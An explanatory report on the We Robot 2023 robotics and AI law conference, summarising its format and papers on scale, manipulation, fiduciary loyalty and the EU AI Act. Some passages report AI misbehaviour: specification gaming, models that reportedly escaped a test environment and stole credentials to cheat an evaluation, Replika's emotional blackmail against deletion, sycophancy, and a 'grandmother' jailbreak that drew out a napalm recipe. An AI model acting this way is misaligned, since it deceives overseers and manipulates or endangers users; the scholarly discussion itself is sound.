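# We Robot 2023: the robotics and AI law conference at Boston University

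## What was We Robot 2023, and how did it run?

We Robot is an annual conference, begun in 2012, where lawyers, engineers and others discuss draft papers on law and policy for robots and artificial intelligence (AI). The twelfth meeting, We Robot 2023, took place on 29 and 30 September 2023 at Boston University School of Law. The law school hosted it jointly with the MIT Media Lab, according to the event page, Boston University School of Law's *We Robot 2023* (2023). University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* also lists Boston University as that year's host.

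The classical definition of a robot is something that senses, thinks and acts, as the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) repeats in *Trusted and Trustworthy AI*. We Robot has used the word more loosely. An earlier call for papers, the University of Ottawa's *Call for Proposals*, defined robots broadly enough to include AI with no body. That breadth mattered in 2023 because the technology on most people's minds was generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. ChatGPT, the best-known example, answers typed questions and has no body, and it had come out ten months before the conference.

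### Founding and purpose

Three law professors founded the series: Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and the late Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa. In 2012, Calo and Froomkin judged that robots were roughly where the internet had been in 1988, according to *Robot Law, book review*, on the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's website. They wanted to identify legal conflicts and work out good policy before those conflicts arose. One of their questions was whether police questioning a robot butler is more like searching the owner's filing cabinet or interrogating the owner's spouse.

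Froomkin gave his reasoning at the 2015 meeting, which the journalist Wendy Grossman covered in her net.wars column *Multiplicity* (2015). He said that if "just one lawyer" had been present when engineers designed the domain name system, the internet's scheme of addresses, that lawyer would have spotted problems that people have wrestled with ever since. Changes are also easier at the start, when less money is at stake. Kristen Thomasen, who returned as a discussant in 2023, gave the car as an example. Its standard layout goes back to a French designer who liked how it looked, and hand brakes would have been faster than foot brakes, but nobody could change the norm now. David Post, who led the 2015 discussion, raised the difficulty of stepping in early while still leaving the technology room to develop.

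The public was already using ChatGPT when the 2023 conference met, so by Froomkin's standard the meeting came late for the chatbot. It was still early for the law, because the European Union had not finished negotiating its AI Act, which two of the Boston papers discussed.

### From abstract to session

Abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words were due by 27 March 2023, and the organisers warned that they would reject longer ones unread. They barred names from the proposal but asked for a separate sheet with each contributor's job title, for example "Associate Professor of Anthropology". In earlier years, when proposals were fully blind, reviewers could not tell whether the proposers had the experience for an ambitious project, or even whether they were one person or a group. The organisers particularly encouraged co-authors from different fields.

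A programme committee of twelve aimed to reply by 21 April, two weeks later than the date in the first announcement on Froomkin's blog, *We Robot 2023 CFP* (2023). Three members, Calo, Woodrow Hartzog and Jason Millar, also had papers on the final programme. Full drafts were due on 31 August, and authors who met the deadline paid no conference fee. Authors proposed their topics four months after ChatGPT's release and finished their drafts nine months after it, which matters when judging what they wrote about generative AI.

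We Robot's single-paper sessions have an unusual format. According to the organisers, a discussant presents the paper instead of its authors. The discussant, an expert the organisers choose for that paper, summarises it, praises its strengths and criticises it, and the authors then reply. This takes about fifteen minutes. The rest of the session is for the audience, who receive the paper in advance.

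The organisers wrote that description for an earlier meeting, but the 2023 records fit it. The event page has a download link for every paper, and the printed programme (We Robot, 2023) names one discussant for each session. The draft *Understanding the Techno-Legal Imaginaries of American Privacy Law Scholars* (Angel, 2023) opens with a note thanking the participants for reading it. The order of speaking and the fifteen minutes come only from the older description.

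We Robot 2023 had eleven papers, six on Friday and five on Saturday, and nine discussants. Seven papers each had an hour and their own discussant. The other four were split between two 75-minute "dual sessions", one on safety and one on the AI Act, in which two papers shared a discussant.

| Paper | Authors | Discussant |
|---|---|---|
| Taking Scale Seriously in Robotics and A.I. Law | Woodrow Hartzog, Mark McKenna | Katie Creel |
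| Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics | Andrew Hundt, Julia Schuller, Severin Kacianka | Lionel P. Robert Jr. |
| Socio-Digital Vulnerability | Ryan Calo, Daniella DiPaola | Judith Donath |
| Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI in Public | Jason Millar, Caitlin Heppner | Kristen Thomasen |
| Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots (on their use in regulating AI) | Kegan Strawn, Daniel Sokol | Kristen Thomasen |
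| Fiduciary Law to Promote Value Alignment in AI Systems | Claire Boine | Lauren Scholz |
| Regulating Police Robots | Max Isaacs, Farhang Heydari, Barry Friedman | Meredith Broussard |
| Legal Aspects of the Development of AI in Medicine (on liability for an autonomous robot-surgeon's mistake) | Igor Vuletic, Ivan Koprivcic | Nicholson Price |
| The European Approach to AI Liability | Beatriz Botero Arcila | Margot Kaminski |
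| General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act | Claire Boine, David Rolnick | Margot Kaminski |
| Understanding the Techno-legal Imaginaries of American Privacy Law Scholars | María P. Angel | Meg Leta Jones |

The event page also lists twelve posters, which were shown for an hour in the law school's atrium on Friday afternoon. Mauricio Figueroa's poster was about "ghostbots", chatbots that imitate dead people. Rui-Jie Yew and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined the limits of copyright liability when developers first train a general model and adapt it later. A poster by Jesse Parent, Avery Lim and Bradly Alicea had ChatGPT in its title, unlike any of the eleven papers.

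The sponsors were the robot maker Boston Dynamics, Microsoft, the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, Yale's Information Society Project and TPRI, a technology policy research group at Boston University.

### The workshop of 28 September

The first day was for practical sessions and had separate registration. The call for papers listed the MIT Media Lab as the venue, but the final agenda listed the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, also in Cambridge. Kate Darling of MIT and Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, welcomed the participants there.

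Bill Smart, an engineer at Oregon State University, ran "Pretend you are a Robot", a regular feature of the series. The audience has to find an object, in 2023 a coffee cup, using only the information that a robot's sensors supply. Smart also brought a live robot that year. Grossman's columns from 2025, among them net.wars' *Predatory inclusion*, include an account of a later version run by other people. Six people played one robot, as a brain, four sensors and a colour sensor, and were told to find a purple shirt. The human sensors could detect things only as far as their fingertips reached. A real colour sensor outputs a stream of numbers, which somebody has to interpret as a colour. The exercise lets lawyers experience how many small engineering decisions are needed to carry out an instruction that looks simple in a statute.

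Over lunch Cindy Grimm ran "Law-botics", a game in which teams tried to launch a robot delivery company that met the needs of its community. Grossman played what appears to be this game, with drones as the delivery robots. Her table decided to fund the Federal Aviation Administration to write and enforce rules, make the service municipal and open to both companies and individuals, and ban advertising on the drones. They chose a public service partly because several competing commercial fleets would have caused more noise and environmental damage. She recalled that players in a similar exercise the year before had produced more specific rules and had also concluded that drones had no advantage over existing delivery services.

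Anastasia Ostrowski led a session on design justice, an approach that puts equity at the centre of design. In another session, DiPaola and Jevan Hutson had participants use makeup and props to fool facial recognition software. In the afternoon, a bus took up to 40 people to Waltham for a robot demonstration. Grossman saw Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas do gymnastics there and asked whether it was useful, writing that a washing machine is smarter and solves a real problem.

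### One attendee's impression

Grossman's October 2023 net.wars column, *The end of cool*, gives one journalist's view of the meeting, though she had attended nearly every one since 2012. She wrote that for much of the conference it felt as if abstract AI (algorithms on computers that cannot move) "had swallowed the robots" that the series was set up to discuss.

The programme partly supports her. Six of the eleven titles on the event page mention robots or robotics, but three of those also mention AI, and the printed programme drops robotics from one of the three, listing Millar and Heppner's paper as *Toward an Ethical Framework for Testing Safety-Critical AI in Public*. The other three of the six are about particular kinds of machine: police robots, robot-surgeons and mobile robots.

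ChatGPT doesn't fully explain this shift, which began earlier. In net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026), Grossman's summary of the 2019 meeting already describes the near-term danger as coming less from robots than from the "pile of math that does some stuff" that people call AI. By 2020, the discussion was about AI exploitation and bias in historical data.

Grossman also found that the mood had cooled. Hartzog told the audience that he had come to the first We Robot believing robots were magic, only to hear Smart describe them as "really fancy hammers". At that meeting, Smart also distinguished robots from other computers by saying that his iPhone could not stab him in bed. In 2023, Lael Odhner suggested instead that a robot is a literary device for expressing discomfort with technology, which Grossman thought was perhaps the closest definition for this kind of conference.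 By her account, discussion had moved over the years from imagined machines to real ones on the street, then to the companies behind them, and lately to the suspicion that technology often distracts from structural change that would do more good.

### Angel's study of the privacy scholars

In the last paper of the conference, María P. Angel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, studied how American privacy scholars' hopes for the law had changed over thirty years. Her material is directly relevant to We Robot because its founders partly copied the design of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (PLSC), as Grossman notes in net.wars. The similarity can be seen in PLSC's 2022 programme, which lists a separate discussion leader for each paper.

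Angel studies what she calls a "techno-legal imaginary", a legal community's vision of the desirable future that regulating new technology could bring about. She adapts the idea from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's "sociotechnical imaginaries", which concern the social order that advances in science and technology, rather than rules, might make possible. Such a vision matters even if it doesn't dominate policy, because it affects what scholars recognize as a legal problem and which remedies they turn to.

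For the recent period, she read papers presented at PLSC between 2008 and 2022 that had a published version or an available draft. For the earlier period, she used law review articles from 1992 to 2007 that those papers cite. She left out most work on government surveillance and the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches, and added oral history interviews with some of the authors, including Hartzog.

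Angel finds two eras. In the first, the era of personal computers and networks, scholars worried that companies and governments could watch people continuously and compile profiles of them. Many wanted to replace industry self-regulation with binding Fair Information Practices, a set of principles from 1973 that let people learn what data others hold about them and correct errors. Some wanted a federal statute. Others doubted that law would be enough and wanted technology to give people control; Froomkin argued in 1996 that without effective data protection laws, only anonymous communication was likely to give them that control. A minority preferred self-regulation, privacy torts or a market in personal data. Most of these scholars envisioned a free, pluralist democracy of self-governing individuals.

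The second era is that of AI and automated decisions. Scholars worry about discrimination, manipulation and economic exploitation, and many now think individual rights are too weak to address them. They want direct limits on what companies may do with data, including bans and duties of loyalty like those a trustee owes. They see privacy as a way to support human flourishing, redistribute power and protect marginalised groups from oppression.

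Grossman summarised the change as a move from individual autonomy to collective benefits and then to flourishing. Angel's account is less linear. She shows that scholars were already defending privacy as a social good in the 1990s. Paul Schwartz, for example, wrote in 1992 that autonomy mattered to society as well as to the individual. Scholars have long discussed power too, but on her reading the belief that privacy law could shift it is newer.

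The evidence that scholars held these views is stronger than the evidence of how many did. Angel refers to "most" American privacy scholars in her abstract but more often to "a big portion" in the body of the draft, and she gives no counts. Her choice of early articles also favours work that later PLSC authors still cited. Her 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Privacy's Algorithmic Turn*, draws on a firmer base of 574 articles from 1990 to 2020 and fifteen interviews, and makes a more careful claim. In it, she finds near-unanimous support for the Fair Information Practices between 2000 and 2007, and "several" scholars converging on duties and prohibitions by the end of the 2010s.

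Some of the people in Boston were therefore part of the history under discussion. The discussant, Meg Leta Jones, also had a stake in the paper, since Angel builds on the "legal construction of technology", Jones's term for the way law makes sense of a technology.

### Later meetings

The annual series held no conference in 2024 because, according to Grossman, the organisers were moving it back to April, its usual month before the pandemic. We Robot Europe, which the University of Miami lists for that year, was a separate event. Leiden University's *ERC Safe & Sound Project attends WE ROBOT Europe and presents paper* (2024) records its first edition in Berlin on 17 October 2024, and its organisers particularly wanted to compare American and European approaches. The annual series did not count it. Boston was the twelfth conference, and the call for papers that We Robot (2025) issued for 2026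 numbers that meeting the fourteenth, so only the 2025 meeting falls between them.

Thomasen hosted and chaired that thirteenth conference in Windsor, Ontario, from 3 to 5 April 2025. According to Windsor Law's *We Robot 2025* (2025), each session still had a single discussant, and the Ian R. Kerr memorial award went to two papers, one on AI companions and family law and the other on consent.

In 2026 the main conference was held in Berlin, on 24 and 25 April. The final programme of We Robot (2026) has fifteen papers in eight sessions, again with one discussant each. Some papers still dealt with physical robots, including who should own them and their use in public safety. Veronica Paternolli and Calo wrote on negligence when AI agents act for people, and Shira Gur-Arieh on how large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, affect legal indeterminacy. We Robot's itinerary lists Boine,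 who had two papers in Boston, on a workshop panel about AI companions. The fifteenth conference is due at the University of Oxford from 22 to 24 April 2027, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027*.

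## What did the papers say about scale, manipulation and loyalty in AI?

Much of technology law starts with a provable injury to one person. Three of the Boston papers dealt with harms that this approach tends to miss. These concerns are typical of the second of Angel's two eras.

### More harm or a different harm?

Lawyers often say that a technology or a remedy "doesn't scale", usually without defining the word. *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026), the published version of their conference paper, distinguishes two meanings. "Scale is more" means that extra activity produces more of the same effects, while "scale is different" means that it produces new kinds of effects.

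Courts are used to weighing larger amounts of the same harm. Under the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), omitting a precaution is negligent when P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of taking the precaution.

Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone on each trip, and an injury costs $20,000. The expected harm is $2 per trip. A $5,000 sensor would prevent all these injuries. Over 1,000 trips the expected harm is $2,000, so the owner can leave the sensor off without being negligent. Over 10,000 trips it is $20,000, and leaving the sensor off is negligent. The answer changes above 2,500 trips, even though the kind of injury is the same. If the precaution were a $5 inspection before every trip, its cost would rise with the expected harm, and the number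 of trips would not change the answer.

McKenna and Hartzog contrast this with herd immunity. Once enough people are immune, a disease stops spreading, which protects even those whose own vaccination failed. No single vaccination has this effect, and they write that reaching 80% of the necessary level does not achieve 80% of herd immunity. Falling short also had a new consequence during the COVID-19 pandemic, because the virus kept circulating and mutated into strains that existing vaccines did not cover.

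Partial vaccine coverage gives some protection, even though sustained spread ends only at a threshold. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, a perfect vaccine must reach two-thirds of the population to stop the spread. If it reaches half, each case leads to 1.5 more, so the outbreak still grows, but more slowly.

The article describes four ways in which scale can change a legal problem:

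- The affected population can change. Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar, argues that large technology companies collect data mainly to find patterns across populations. They can apply those patterns to anyone with the same features, not only to the people who supplied the data.
- New problems can emerge. An employer who rejects applicants for an arbitrary reason does limited damage, because other employers have different quirks. Creel, the paper's discussant, and Deborah Hellman have argued that one widely used algorithm can lock the same people out of jobs everywhere.
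- Old assumptions can fail. Asking for consent to data collection seems reasonable on one website, but people who face such requests constantly cannot make a meaningful choice about any of them.
- Workable remedies can change. Electric cars were so quiet that pedestrians did not notice them, and regulators required artificial engine noise. That makes sense only when there are enough electric cars to matter, and it may become pointless if people stop listening for engines.

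Scale can also affect the choice of court remedy. A class action adds up its members' losses but may not help others affected by the same activity, while an injunction might. McKenna and Hartzog also stress that attention to scale can justify less regulation, for example when a practice becomes so common that people adapt to it.

*Taking Scale Seriously in Robotics and A.I. Law* (2023) changed considerably after the Boston conference. The draft counted a harm as "more" only if it grew roughly in proportion to the activity. The article drops that condition, so a harm that grows faster can also count. A new section explains how lawmakers go wrong when they overlook new kinds of effect. For instance, if they see cryptocurrency only as a financial risk, they will turn to the securities regulator and miss the environmental damage from mining.

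The article now opens with generative AI, which the draft mentioned mainly as a warning. In pending copyright lawsuits, plaintiffs say that developers could have licensed the works they used to train their models. McKenna and Hartzog respond that training is practically worthless without an enormous amount of data, so courts must ask whether licensing is feasible at that scale. They add that the answer would not settle whether the training is lawful.

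Grossman agreed in net.wars that scale creates difference, but objected that the threshold is rarely clear. The article offers no test for finding it. Its authors accept that a difference sometimes becomes clear only after it has appeared, and they recommend periodic reviews of the rules and early caution where harm may be irreversible. They give the example of facial recognition, which they think lawmakers can still restrict without unacceptable downsides, but not for long.

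They also point to bills that apply only above a certain size. One, from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, uses 50 million monthly users in the United States as one of its criteria. That threshold is easy to apply, but there is no particular reason to think a new kind of harm begins there. Caution has a different weakness, since almost any technology might turn out to be different at scale. The distinction is more useful for raising questions early than for deciding when to act.

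### Replika and vulnerability

Grossman also thought it was unclear whom a technology makes vulnerable as it grows. In *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, DiPaola and Calo answer that everyone is vulnerable sometimes and that others can create and exploit that state, which she found logical and fair.

They begin with Replika, a companion chatbot made by the company Luka. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to stop collecting Italian users' data or face fines, saying that minors were receiving inappropriate messages and that the app had no safeguards for them. Luka apparently responded by ending erotic conversation for everyone. Some users had formed romantic attachments to their chatbots, which began to reject them overnight. Users reacted so strongly that Luka posted information about suicide prevention. Within two months it restored the old behaviour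 for people who had joined before 1 February.

An intervention on behalf of children had led to harm among adults. DiPaola and Calo think the law is prone to this because it treats vulnerability as a fixed status. The main US law on children's online privacy, for example, protects children under 13. An adult who turns to alcohol after a trauma and becomes attached to a chatbot is in no protected group. DiPaola and Calo prefer the bioethicist Florencia Luna's description of vulnerability as "a layer and not a label".

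Their own term, socio-digital vulnerability, means people's susceptibility in digital environments to interference with their choices, relationships or sense of self. Decisional interference exploits biases or psychological data to steer behaviour. The authors imagine a service that encourages flirting and then sells erotic chat late at night, when users are most susceptible. Social interference manipulates people's social surroundings, for instance through machines that imitate humans. Sony's newer AIBO robot dog costs $2,900, plus $300 a year for a cloud service that lets it "grow". The subscription gives Sony a financial interest in keeping owners attached.

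Constitutive interference shapes beliefs and identity. A platform might lead someone to identify as an outdoors enthusiast in order to sell them camping gear, and use artificial agents to encourage the new identity. DiPaola and Calo admit that this part of their account is more speculative.

They look for a remedy in the legal scholar Samuel Bray's distinction between harm rules and power rules. Harm rules punish or compensate harm, as when a court imprisons an armed robber. Power rules change how much power each party has. For example, a law could require bulletproof windows in shops that stay open late, or ban guns. Grossman summarised power rules as those that let individuals protect themselves, but Bray's category also covers rules that weaken the stronger party.

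Under a harm rule for Replika, Luka might have to pay fines for sexual messages to children or compensate distressed users. Under a power rule, Luka might be unable to withdraw a companion unless it followed a plan that users had seen before they became attached. The Garante's order had features of both, since it responded to a specific harm by cutting off the company's access to data. But Luka could still change a companion overnight, which was what hurt the adult users.

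DiPaola and Calo make four proposals:

- Let consumers pay more at the start instead of subscribing, so that companies gain less from keeping them engaged.
- Require companies to go on supporting social features to which people become attached, or to plan for the end of the relationship, and to show users the plan beforehand.
- Let users sue for the wrongful withdrawal of a social agent, on the model of old claims against people who broke up a marriage.
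- Require labels on artificial social agents, or warnings about attachment.

Some of these fit the theory better than others. A right to sue compensates people afterwards, as a harm rule does, although the threat of lawsuits would also give users more power in advance. A duty to keep supporting erotic chat could conflict with an order like the Garante's. The authors concede in a footnote that labels may not work well, because people treat a machine as a social partner even when they understand the technology. Legislators have nevertheless shown some support for labels. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), lists chatbot disclosures among the narrow subjects that most state AI laws address.

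It is harder to establish how well digital manipulation works. DiPaola and Calo call this an empirical question and warn that technology companies have reason to exaggerate their influence, because doing so helps them sell advertising. Replika is good evidence that a company can hurt attached users by taking something away, but much weaker evidence that it can control what they buy or believe.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) cites research that found sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in assistants trained on human feedback. The research also found that maximising engagement gives systems an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. These findings concern how training affects assistants and do not by themselves establish how much assistants change their users. The Replika case therefore supports rules about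 withdrawal more directly than rules about persuasion.

Calo (2024) used the concept again in a talk also titled *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, which kept the same three forms of interference and again called for policies that address imbalances of power.

### Can the law make AI loyal?

DiPaola and Calo mentioned duties of loyalty as another possible response. In *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, Boine (2023) tried to work out what such a duty would require. She told readers the draft was still a work in progress.

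A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, has power over another person's affairs and is hard for that person to monitor. The duty of care requires competence, and the duty of loyalty requires the fiduciary to act in the interest of the person served. Boine borrows an example of disloyalty from Hartzog and Neil Richards. The retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant but found that they disliked coupons that revealed this, so it began to hide those coupons among irrelevant ones for items such as wine glasses and lawnmower blades. Hartzog and Richards consider this a clear breach of loyalty, though it has nothing to do with a duty of care.

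Boine separates disloyal companies from disloyal systems. A disloyal company's interests conflict with those of its users. Social media platforms, for example, profit from compulsive use, and Snapchat used people's conversations with its chatbot to target advertising. Users may not know what the company wants or what it can infer about them.

A system can also be disloyal when the company means well. This is a problem of value alignment, which means making an AI system pursue its goals in ways that fit human values. Engineers usually train a system on something measurable that stands in for the real goal. In 1998, engineers who wanted a system to land an aircraft trained it on its score in a flight simulator. The system reached the target score without learning to land, by exploiting overflow errors, which occur when a number is too large for the program to store.

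Boine's other example is an image classifier for skin lesions. Most of the training images of tumours included a ruler, so the system became more likely to diagnose cancer whenever a ruler was in the picture. It was accurate in training, but the pattern it had learned did not carry over to ordinary use.

Much more capable systems still game the goals they are given. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the internal systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. As with the flight simulator, a good score no longer showed that the system had the ability being tested.

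The difference between company and system matters in court because a breach of loyalty usually depends on intention. Boine cites a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision under which a lawyer who conceals that they benefit personally from a contract with a client is disloyal, but one who drafts a will carelessly is only negligent. An AI system that learns the wrong goal seems closer to negligence.

Boine expects judges to look at the purpose a company designed its system for. That is difficult when a system has no single purpose, the subject of her other Boston paper, written with Rolnick. It is also difficult when a company denies intending its system's behaviour, as Replika's chief executive did when its chatbots used emotional blackmail to stop users from deleting the app.

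Boine's closest precedent is a 2020 complaint in which Massachusetts regulators accused the trading app Robinhood of breaching a fiduciary duty, arguing that its algorithm did a broker's work. She says the case proves that imposing such duties is feasible, but the complaint shows only that a regulator was willing to try to impose them.

Boine therefore wants Congress to decide which companies are AI fiduciaries and to give them duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. The Federal Trade Commission or a new agency would develop measurable standards. She starts with six criteria from Anthony Aguirre and colleagues, including whether users can see a system's goals, whether it is free of the developer's financial interests, and how well it responds to users' instructions. The agency would carry out routine and surprise audits, collect complaints and publish annual reports. Penalties would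 range from fines to restrictions on a company's operations.

An assistant would mainly serve the user, following requests unless they posed a risk to others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) sets a different limit, favouring loyalty to the user unless an action would break the law. It warns that a developer's own definition of harmlessness can interfere with that loyalty.

Boine also recommends paid subscriptions. Lina Khan and David Pozen had objected to an earlier proposal to impose fiduciary duties on digital platforms, arguing that making a site like Facebook less addictive would hurt its shareholders, to whom its directors also owe duties. Boine replies that a company with paying customers would have to please them. Replika is an awkward case for this argument because it sold subscriptions, and Boine herself says that the company's interest in keeping subscribers conflicted with a therapist's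 duty to help patients become independent. This is a reason to prefer DiPaola and Calo's idea of upfront payment.

Later work argues that courts need not wait for Congress. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that courts can already apply fiduciary duties by examining how a company markets an AI system, how the system presents itself and how people rely on it. Lange also bases the duties on the reliance that a product's design encourages, and holds that a developer can breach them without harming anyone. He applies the duty of loyalty to the choice of training objectives. This partly avoids Boine's problem with intention, because someone chose to reward engagement, even if they didn't choose everything the system learned as a result.

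It may still be unclear who owes the duty. *AI Agents are not ready* notes that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all influence an AI agent, a system that acts on someone's behalf. Lange answers that those who share control share the duties, but he leaves open what happens when people run or modify a model themselves.

Measuring loyalty is the weakest part of Boine's scheme. A month after the conference, Benthall and Shekman (2023) published a procedure for designers and auditors in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*. Designers and auditors would establish the system's context, whom it serves and what is in those people's best interests before checking whether it is loyal. The Loyal Agents Initiative's *Loyal Agent Evals* attempts such a check with 47 scenarios. The initiative cautions that the pass rates describe those scenarios and are not broad evidence,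 and it has yet to establish how much the AI judge's verdicts vary between runs.

Even a better test could have the flight-simulator problem. A loyalty score is another measurable substitute for a goal, so a system trained to raise it might learn to pass audits without serving its users. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, also doubts whether monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

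Congress has not enacted anything like Boine's scheme. The closest proposal in Genasci Smith and colleagues' brief is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner put forward as a discussion draft in June 2026. The bill would require providers of agents to register with the FTC and would prohibit self-serving conduct at users' expense. The brief's main example of this risk is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other retailers but does not tell customers how it weighs those retailers' products against Amazon's own.

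## Could existing and proposed law handle general-purpose AI?

Boine wanted Congress to create new duties for AI companies. The European Union was already writing its own law, the AI Act, but Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argued that its drafters had designed it for the wrong kind of AI. The first draft sorted systems into risk classes by intended purpose, the use a provider states for its product. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of tasks and is not built for one stated use.

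### Where intended purpose came from

The idea comes from product-safety law. For example, a manufacturer of geotextiles, which are permeable fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground, must meet one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. Consumer law works in a similar way. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony after six months because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. The difference mattered because the seller had sold the pony for competitions with a height limit.

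Under the Commission's draft of April 2021, a provider set the intended purpose of an AI system through its instructions, sales material and technical documents. That purpose helped determine whether the system was high-risk. It also determined how accurate the system had to be and limited the testing, which did not have to "go beyond what is necessary to achieve that purpose".

Boine and Rolnick think public scandals had narrowed officials' picture of AI. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Two years later came the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a company used Facebook data to target voters. Both companies relied on fairly simple statistics (COMPAS used five or six variables for each score) and neither called its product AI, but journalists and policymakers did. The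 EU's definitions changed over the same period:

| Date | Institution | What counted as AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Commission | Systems that analyse their environment and act "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve goals |
| April 2021 | Commission | Software that uses listed techniques, including statistics, to produce outputs for "human-defined objectives" |
| December 2022 | Council | Systems with "elements of autonomy" that infer how to achieve objectives |
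| June 2023 | Parliament | Machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" and "explicit or implicit objectives" |

On this account, the 2021 draft treated AI as statistical software that helps someone make a decision, with harms that fall on individuals, come from bad data and arise only in sensitive settings such as courts or job applications.

The scandals probably explain less than Boine and Rolnick suggest. The EU based the Act on its power to regulate the internal market, and product-safety law would have led it to rely on intended purpose anyway. The difficulty was the risk classes rather than the 2021 definition of AI, which was wide enough for a language model because it covered deep learning and listed "content" among the possible outputs.

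The timing supports their criticism better. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no single intended purpose, in June 2020, four months after the Commission set out its approach in a White Paper but ten months before it proposed the Act. Researchers later got a large language model to reproduce COMPAS's risk scores, although nobody had built it for that.

### A résumé screener and a chatbot

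Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their résumés. The 2021 draft listed recruitment, including the screening of applications, among its high-risk uses, so the tool is high-risk. Before selling it, the provider must assess the risks, use training data that represent the likely applicants, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The provider knows what to test for, such as bias against protected groups.

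Now suppose an employer pastes the same résumés into a general chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates. The chatbot's provider describes it as an assistant for writing and answering questions, so its intended purpose does not make it high-risk. The provider therefore has to do little beyond making sure people know they are dealing with a machine, even though the applicants face much the same danger as before.

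Boine and Rolnick concluded that the employer would break the rules by using the chatbot this way. The draft was less clear, because its provision on changing a system's purpose applied to systems that were already high-risk. Either way, an employer could hardly do the provider's work without access to the training data and details of the model. The provider could not do it in advance either, because it would not know which population the data had to represent. Boine and Rolnick expected some users to ignore the rules and others to avoid general-purpose AI in high-risk settings. They doubted that schools or local authorities could afford to adapt a model themselves.

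Other harms were unrelated to any listed use. ChatGPT falsely accused an American radio host of embezzlement. Researchers also reversed a drug-discovery model's preference for low toxicity, and it proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Better data would not have prevented that, because the model was working as designed.

### The changes before and after ChatGPT

Lawmakers had noticed the problem before ChatGPT. In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed to exempt general-purpose systems and make anyone who used one for a high-risk purpose responsible as its provider. In May 2022 it instead gave most of the high-risk duties to the original providers, unless their instructions excluded high-risk uses. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers would simply add that exclusion. In November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, the Council settled on a text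 that left the details for later.

The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own version. In June 2023 it added separate rules for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Their providers would have to:

- reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, and document any that remained;
- check their data sources for suitability and bias;
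- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity;
- limit energy use;
- give documentation to companies that build on the model, and register it in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data and design their models not to produce illegal content.

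Boine and Rolnick considered this a significant improvement but thought nobody could meet the predictability requirement. Developers keep discovering abilities they did not plan. GPT-4 could play chess, for instance, probably because its training data contained descriptions of games. Nobody can test every input in every context, and a benchmark result applies only to one task at one time.

Boine and Rolnick also objected to self-reporting. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of catastrophic risks that Meta denied, so companies with similar models could report very different dangers. A company that reported more risk would reach the market later, which gives every company a reason to report less. Open-source models are a further difficulty because anyone can modify them after the provider's assessment. Parliament's rules covered open-source foundation models, and they described the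 debate over this without taking a position.

They say it is impossible to make general-purpose AI predictable, but they also say that lawmakers should not lower the standard to suit the industry and that companies should release only systems that have been proved safe. Together, these positions would keep every general-purpose model off the market, though they do not draw that conclusion themselves.

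Boine and Rolnick's recommendations are more modest. One is that providers should publicly disclose "hand patches", fixes that block a particular misuse. For example, a user got ChatGPT to give a recipe for napalm by asking it to imitate a late grandmother who used to recite one at bedtime. They want disclosure because blocking that prompt leaves the underlying weakness in place. It would let regulators see how often a company is patching, although it could also help people look for ways around each patch.

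They would also let victims report incidents, extend reporting to criminal uses and harms to society, and publish the reports, as the aviation industry does. They want the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, to hear from whistleblowers.

### What the adopted Act changed

General-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects in the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The European Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, note that the final text replaced Parliament's separate categories with "general-purpose AI". The text distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT models, from a system built on it, such as ChatGPT.

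Under the EU AI Act as adopted, a system's intended purpose still determines whether it is high-risk, but providers of general-purpose models have duties however the models are used. They must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarise the training content. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

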